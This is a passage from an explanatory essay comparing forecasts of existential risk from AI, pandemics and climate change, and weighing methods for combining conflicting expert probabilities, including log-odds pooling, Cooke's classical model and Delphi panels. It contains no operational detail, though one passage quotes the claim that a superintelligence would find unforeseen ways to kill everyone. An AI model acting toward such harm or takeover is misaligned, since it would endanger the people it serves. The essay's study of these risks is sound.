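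Most existing forecasts are lower than Ord's. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both thought engineered or natural pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, so their figure for pathogens must have been lower, less than an eighth of Ord's 3.3%. Halstead's report cites Metaculus forecasts that imply about a 7% chance of synthetic biology killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and about a 0.7% chance of it killing more than 95%.

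Part of the difference comes from the question, because Ord's estimate covers any permanent loss of humanity's potential, including a world in which many people survive but civilisation never recovers. That could matter a great deal for pandemics, which seem more likely to leave scattered survivors than to kill everyone. But such outcomes would have to account for most of Ord's 3.3% to reconcile him with the superforecasters. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that Ord warned readers his numbers are meant only to show the right order of magnitude. The eightfold gap is close to a whole order of magnitude, so this warning doesn't explain much of it.

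Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism and were probably more worried than a typical biologist, who might give an even lower figure. The organisers had teams debate AI but not extinction from pathogens, because detailed discussion of pathogens could help someone build a weapon. They asked about extinction from pathogens only in separate surveys at the beginning and end.

Biosecurity researchers sensibly avoid publishing their most worrying ideas, but this means outsiders can't check whether those ideas are any good. An outsider who hears that specialists know of a threat they can't describe has to rely on the specialists' reputations and track records. She also can't tell whether a sceptic has heard of that threat.

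Some specialists have criticised longtermists' influence on their field. In a 2019 article, Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats, asked whether large philanthropic grants would make biosecurity researchers focus on the wrong risks. One forum member thought her main objection was that the disasters Open Philanthropy worried about were extremely unlikely in the near future. The foundation could agree and still fund the work because it cares about the longer term. Thorstad has also quoted a forum post as evidence of a wider backlash among specialists, but a reader who checked the post found that it gave no examples. Nobody seems to have surveyed a broad sample of biologists, so the extent of the disagreement is unknown.

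### Which way longtermists depart from specialists

The critics suspect that longtermists accept experts who support the causes they already favour. Longtermists would embrace Lenton's and Rockström's warnings if they simply exaggerated every danger, and would be less worried about AI and engineered pathogens if they simply deferred to cautious official bodies. Their priorities fit the critics' suspicion. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* describes how MacAskill ranks AI and biological weapons among the gravest threats while treating climate change as something that need not doom civilisation. But people who honestly concluded that AI was more dangerous would also make it their priority, so the ranking alone can't show whether longtermists chose their causes before their experts.

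Whether Ord seems more or less alarmed than specialists depends on which specialists he is compared with. His 10% for AI was twice the median in the 2022 and 2023 surveys of conference authors, though it matched the median in December 2024. His estimate for pandemics was well above that of the tournament's superforecasters. His 1 in 1,000 for climate change may also be higher than a typical climate scientist would give. Several forum members guess that it is, and Thorstad thinks it is far too high. Ord may therefore be more alarmed than the typical specialist about all three dangers. He seems dismissive of climate risk only when compared with the most worried climate scientists, who haven't published a probability to compare with his.

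No one appears to have asked climate scientists for such a probability in a large survey. An outsider can therefore compare Russell with Lenton, or one official panel with another, but not the two fields' typical opinions. Longtermists who cite the 5% median for AI and then say that climate experts don't expect extinction are comparing a survey result with an impression of what climate experts think.

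Longtermists apply a clearer double standard when judging how a disaster could cause extinction. Halstead gives climate change a low probability partly because he can't find a route from warming to extinction. Ord similarly said he knew of no scientifically established way that nuclear war with existing arsenals would cause extinction. Yet when Xing asked how an AI would kill everyone, Soares answered that the details hardly matter, because a superintelligence would find methods nobody has thought of.

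This difference has some justification. An intelligent enemy would search for weaknesses, and a person designing a virus might too, but a heatwave does not. The indirect climate risks also involve people, though, who could start wars or build new weapons under pressure. Unknown routes to catastrophe therefore deserve some weight in both cases. Suppose Halstead allowed a 1% chance that his analysis had missed something important, and a 1% risk of existential catastrophe if it had. That alone would add a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times his best guess for the indirect risk but still a thousandth of Ord's estimate for AI.

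## How could conflicting opinions be combined?

When AI researchers, superforecasters and safety leaders disagree, an outsider can combine their estimates into a single probability instead of picking one group. Several formulas do this, and the choice of formula can affect the result as much as the choice of experts.

### Two ways to average

The simplest method is a weighted average of the probabilities. If n groups give probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and their weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, the combined probability is

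P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Another method averages log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Their weighted average is

L = w₁ ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ / (1 − pₙ))

which converts back into a probability as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Take four medians: 5% from the AI authors surveyed in 2023, 3% from the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, 0.38% from the tournament's superforecasters and 25% from the safety leaders. With equal weights, the average probability is

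(5% + 3% + 0.38% + 25%) ÷ 4 ≈ 8.3%

The corresponding log-odds are −2.94, −3.48, −5.57 and −1.10. They average −3.27, which converts to 3.7%, less than half of the other answer. Changing the weights moves the result further:

| Weights | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8.3% | 3.7% |
| 70% on superforecasters, 10% on each other group | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| Equal, without the safety leaders | 2.8% | 1.8% |
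| Equal, without the superforecasters | 11% | 7.5% |

The table shows only how much the result depends on how the opinions are combined. The same opinions produce results from 0.9% to 11%. None of these results is an estimate of the risk, because the groups answered different questions. The tournament's two figures cover only extinction by 2100, while the other two include permanent disempowerment, and the AI authors' question had no deadline.

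High estimates dominate an average of probabilities. The safety leaders' 25% adds 6.25 percentage points to the equal-weight average, so the result would be 6.25% even if everyone else said zero. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038% instead of 0.38%, the average would still be about 8.3%, but the average of log-odds would drop from 3.7% to 1.2%.

Averaging log-odds gives a lot of weight to anyone who is nearly certain, in either direction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. If he were added to the four groups as a fifth member with equal weight, the average probability would rise to 27% and the average of log-odds to 32%. The method cannot include anyone who says exactly 0% or 100%, because their log-odds would be infinite.

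Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds each have a mathematical advantage. Averaging log-odds gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after combining their opinions. Suppose two people put a risk at 50% and 10%, then both learn something that multiplies the odds by four. Averaging their log-odds gives 25% before the news. Updating that 25% gives 57%, and so does updating each person's estimate first and then averaging the log-odds. Averaging their probabilities gives 30% before the news. Updating that 30% gives 63%, but updating each estimate first and then averaging gives 55%.

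Averaging probabilities keeps the estimates for separate risks consistent with the estimate for their total. Suppose one person gives a 1% chance of extinction from engineered viruses and 9% from loss of control of AI, while another gives the reverse. Averaging the probabilities gives 5% for each route and 10% in total. Averaging the log-odds gives about 3.1% for each route and 6.1% in total, which is lower than the 10% total both people started with.

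In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an AI forecasting prize contest, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty about each step of an argument spans several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%. In the forum discussion, he wrote that there are fairly sound reasons to use the geometric mean of odds (equivalent to averaging log-odds) as the default for this problem, but granted that there is also a reasonable case for simple means.

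That case is strong when the disagreement is about which picture of the world is right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the pessimists are right and the risk is 30%, and a 90% chance that the optimists are right and it is 0.1%. Someone who doesn't know which picture is right faces a risk of about 3.1%, the ordinary average, even though the world is most likely quite safe. The tournament's experts and superforecasters still disagreed after months of sharing evidence, which suggests their dispute is largely of this kind. Averaging probabilities therefore seems the better default here, though the result then depends heavily on whether the safety leaders are included.

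Both averages can also understate the combined evidence. If two independent experts each move from 2% to 7.5% after seeing different evidence, together they support 25%, as calculated earlier, but either average gives 7.5%. How far to go beyond an average depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps.

### How many opinions a crowd is worth

Goldman's warning about dependent witnesses has a counterpart for averages. Suppose the errors of n experts are equally large on average, and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and if it is 1, everyone makes the same error. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

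n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If 100 experts' errors correlate at 0.3, they carry about as much information as 3.3 independent experts. With n experts whose errors are independent, the variance of the average error is the variance of one error divided by n. A correlation of ρ between errors multiplies that by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, which is 30.7 here, and 100 ÷ 30.7 ≈ 3.3.

Adding more people whose errors are correlated soon adds little information. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so 2,778 AI authors whose errors correlated at 0.3 would also be worth about 3.3 independent ones. Ten experts from different fields whose errors correlated at only 0.1 would be worth about 5.3, so a small mixed panel can be more informative than a survey of a whole profession.

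Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for mistakes that forecasters share. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its tournament, one reader was struck by how narrow the intervals were for the risk of extinction from all causes. For the superforecasters, the upper bound was only twice the lower one. Another reader explained that the interval shows uncertainty about the median superforecaster's answer, not each forecaster's own uncertainty. The interval would be just as narrow if all the superforecasters had made the same mistake.

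Nobody can measure ρ, the correlation between forecasters' errors, for forecasts of extinction, because nobody has observed the errors. It is probably well above zero, since the tournament's experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress. Many of the tournament's experts have ties to effective altruism, so they probably also share sources with the safety leaders. Counting these experts and the safety leaders as one group and halving the weight of each lowers the average probability from 8.3% to 6.5%, and the probability implied by the average log-odds from 3.7% to 2.7%.

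An individual combining his own judgment with other people's faces the same difficulty. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 42.22% as its author's own view and 17.42% as his view after adjustment. He had published a much lower figure a year earlier, and most of the increase came from a change of method. He had decided that his old adjustment was completely wrong and had lowered his estimate more than tenfold. Because the result depends so heavily on the method, two decimal places overstate its precision.

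### Weighting experts by their test scores

Equal weights ignore differences in skill, but an outsider who sets the weights herself may simply favour the experts she already agrees with. In 1991 the risk analyst Roger Cooke published a method, which he called the classical model, that sets the weights with a test:

1. An analyst writes test questions, usually ten or more, about the experts' own field. She knows the answers or soon will, but the experts don't.
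2. For each question, every expert gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
3. The analyst scores calibration. If an expert's ranges are right, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle intervals and 5% above the highest. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much through bad luck.
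4. She scores informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow compared with a very spread-out baseline.
5. She multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off.
6. She uses the weights to average the experts' answers to the question she actually cares about.

Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For Ana, one true value falls below her lowest number, one above her highest, and four in each of the two middle intervals. For Ben, three fall below, three above, and two in each middle interval, so his 90% ranges miss six of the ten true values. Ana's calibration score is about 0.83 and Ben's is about 0.002. Even if Ben's narrower ranges make him twice as informative, Ana gets more than 99% of the weight. The model rewards precision only among experts who are reasonably well calibrated.

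A fair comparison of Cooke's classical model with equal weights requires test questions that weren't used to set the weights. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke took 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions, and scored the results on the rest. Cooke's weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Their advantage came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were somewhat better calibrated. However, Cooke was judging his own method, and in 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen had found no reliable advantage in an earlier set of studies. The classical model probably helps when good test questions exist, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

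Researchers who model AI risk have borrowed some related techniques. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how language models of different abilities would change each parameter in a model of some harm. They first do simple calibration exercises. These teach experts to give better ranges, unlike Cooke's test, which is used to set how much each expert's answer counts. Superforecasters question the experts' reasons during the discussion. To reduce overconfidence, the experts also give the lowest and highest plausible values before a best guess, which is part of a procedure called IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also uses experts to turn AI benchmark results into estimates of risk.

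Even for these narrower problems, expert estimates are hard to get. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, notes that few people know both AI development and the area where the harm would occur, and that formal elicitation is slow and expensive. Checking the estimates against actual outcomes remains an unsolved problem.

Extinction poses a more basic problem because Cooke's test questions must resemble the real one closely enough for skill to carry over, and no suitable ones exist. Benchmark questions can't show whether someone can judge humanity's chances of recovering. Weighting the tournament's participants by accuracy would also have hardly changed their average estimate of long-run risk, because accuracy was almost unrelated to those estimates.

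Questions about smaller harms are closer to the question of extinction. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about losses from cybercrime, a major government restricting the release of an AI model, and the chance that one of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism. In a few years, the outcomes could show which panelists understand how societies react to AI. That would justify giving those panelists more weight, but only on that part of the extinction question.

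### Discussion before averaging

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, is meant to improve experts' opinions before anyone combines them. A facilitator puts the question to each expert separately and asks for a number and the reasons for it. She then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and arguments, and the experts revise their answers. After a few rounds, when the answers have mostly stopped changing, she reports the median and the remaining spread.

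*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends repeated rounds of anonymous elicitation to limit groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities. Anonymity lets a junior researcher disagree with a Turing Award winner, and lets the winner change position, without embarrassment. Structured elicitation is already standard in some high-stakes fields, including nuclear safety, according to *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

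A Delphi panel can converge without learning anything. Suppose three experts give 1%, 5% and 30%, see the median, and each move halfway towards it out of politeness. Their answers become 3%, 5% and 17.5%, and the average falls from 12% to 8.5% although nobody has offered a new argument. A facilitator should therefore ask everyone who moves which reason persuaded them.

The 2022 tournament came closest to a large Delphi exercise on extinction, but its participants argued directly, in teams. One participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, said he never felt connected to his team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and would have preferred three to five people. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Using a facilitator to pass on arguments without saying which team made them might have worked better. However, the later and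 much longer discussion among 22 people also failed to bring the sides together, so a better procedure would probably not remove most of the disagreement.

Some researchers now replace the panel with language models that play the experts. *Scalable Delphi* applies this idea to risk estimation and names cyberattacks as one of the areas where AI risk models are most developed. Using models makes it practical to run a panel hundreds of times. But copies of one model learned from the same text, so they are likely to make the same errors. A panel of 1,000 simulated experts whose errors had a correlation of 0.9 would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent experts. On extinction, the models would also have learned mostly from the human opinions that an outsider is trying to combine.

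### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject combining the estimates at all. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do, or by deriving it from a reliable theory. Astronomers do both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. There are no similar past events or reliable theory for extinction from AI, so they conclude that the estimates are guesses. The tournament's figures support this conclusion. A quarter of its AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of its superforecasters gave a number too close to zero to see on a graph.

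A forecaster without a method could still appeal to her record, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that records are almost no evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. Under the Brier rule, giving a 1% chance to an event whose real chance is one in a million worsens her score by about 0.0001 on average. Saying 70% when the real chance is 60% worsens it by 0.01, a hundred times as much, so even enormous exaggeration of rare risks would be hard to detect among her errors on ordinary questions. In their example, distinguishing a perfect forecaster from one who is perfect except that she never goes below 1% would take about a hundred million forecasts under a logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier rule.

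Those numbers assume that very few of the questions concern rare events. If a forecaster correctly gave a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about ten should happen, and the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. Researchers could therefore identify people who exaggerate rare dangers in general by asking them only about rare dangers. They still couldn't tell whether skill at forecasting dam failures or plane crashes carries over to AI, so a weaker form of the objection still holds.

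Narayanan and Kapoor think averaging doesn't make the estimates reliable, because forecasters may share the same biases. They think people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. If they had to use the estimates, they would prefer the superforecasters', since trained forecasters did better than domain experts in past research. But the tournament's results up to 2025 give little support for that preference on AI, where the experts did better.

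They hold governments to a particularly high standard, arguing that the state in a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious objection to laws that would ban open AI models, for example. But people who never agreed to run the risk from AI could use the same principle against the companies that impose it on them.

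The public may also misunderstand what an expert's probability is based on. Valentine (2026) points out in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that a client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of losing everything would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed. Experts who give a probability of extinction should say at once that it is a judgment.

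Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position, and in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) they added that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risk, and that it is unclear even whether a policy would help or harm. They would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb harm, through measures such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. These help whether or not superintelligence is coming. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) asks for stronger justification when a government acts before any harm has appeared, restricts companies that didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

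They republished their 2024 essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and wrote that the estimates had become no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they accept expected-value calculations for pandemics. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries, and governments still didn't pay it. They also think policymakers invest far too little in protecting society against AI risks with well-understood causes. So in practice they disagree with people worried about extinction mainly over restrictions on AI development.

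Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people rely on probabilities even when they decline to state them. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) notes that Narayanan and Kapoor say restricting AI would probably increase the risk, and asks "by how much?" They also want policies that suit a range of risk estimates, and she asks "what range?" These questions are fair, though Hickman worked at the time for Metaculus, a forecasting platform with an interest in the answer.

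A simple calculation shows what a decision implies. Suppose a measure costs C, would remove a fraction r of the risk, and would prevent a loss of L if the catastrophe was coming. By expected value, it is worth paying for if the probability of catastrophe, p, satisfies

p > C / (r × L)

Suppose a government values preventing the catastrophe at $100 trillion and thinks a safety programme would remove a tenth of the risk (both numbers are invented). A $10 billion programme is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.1%. Every figure in the table of averages is above that, so the choice of method doesn't affect the decision. A $500 billion programme needs a risk above 5%, so it is worthwhile under the equal-weight average of 8.3% but not under the one of 3.7%. Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion about modest measures in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a much fuller economic model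 in which even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety.

However, a government that rejects the programme hasn't necessarily judged the risk to be low. It may think the programme would do little to reduce the risk (a small r) or would increase it (a negative r), in which case no probability of catastrophe could justify the programme. Decisions therefore reflect views about both the risk and the remedy, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the remedy is often just as uncertain.

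Stating numbers also makes inconsistent views easier to catch, as *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* unintentionally shows. Hickman imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the overall risk, ten times the sceptic's total. Nobody could have found the mistake if the sceptic had said only "extremely unlikely" and "more worried".

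Policymakers who use a combined estimate also need to know what it assumes about policy. One of Hanania's readers observed that some optimists may expect governments to restrict dangerous AI, so their optimism is no argument against restrictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that governments will act, with a risk of 0.1% if they do and 3% if they don't. Her overall estimate is

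0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%

which is almost exactly the superforecasters' median. A government that read her 0.39% as permission to do nothing would face the 3% instead. Before averaging anyone's estimates, researchers should ask for the risk with and without the policy under discussion, as the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey did for slow and rapid AI progress.
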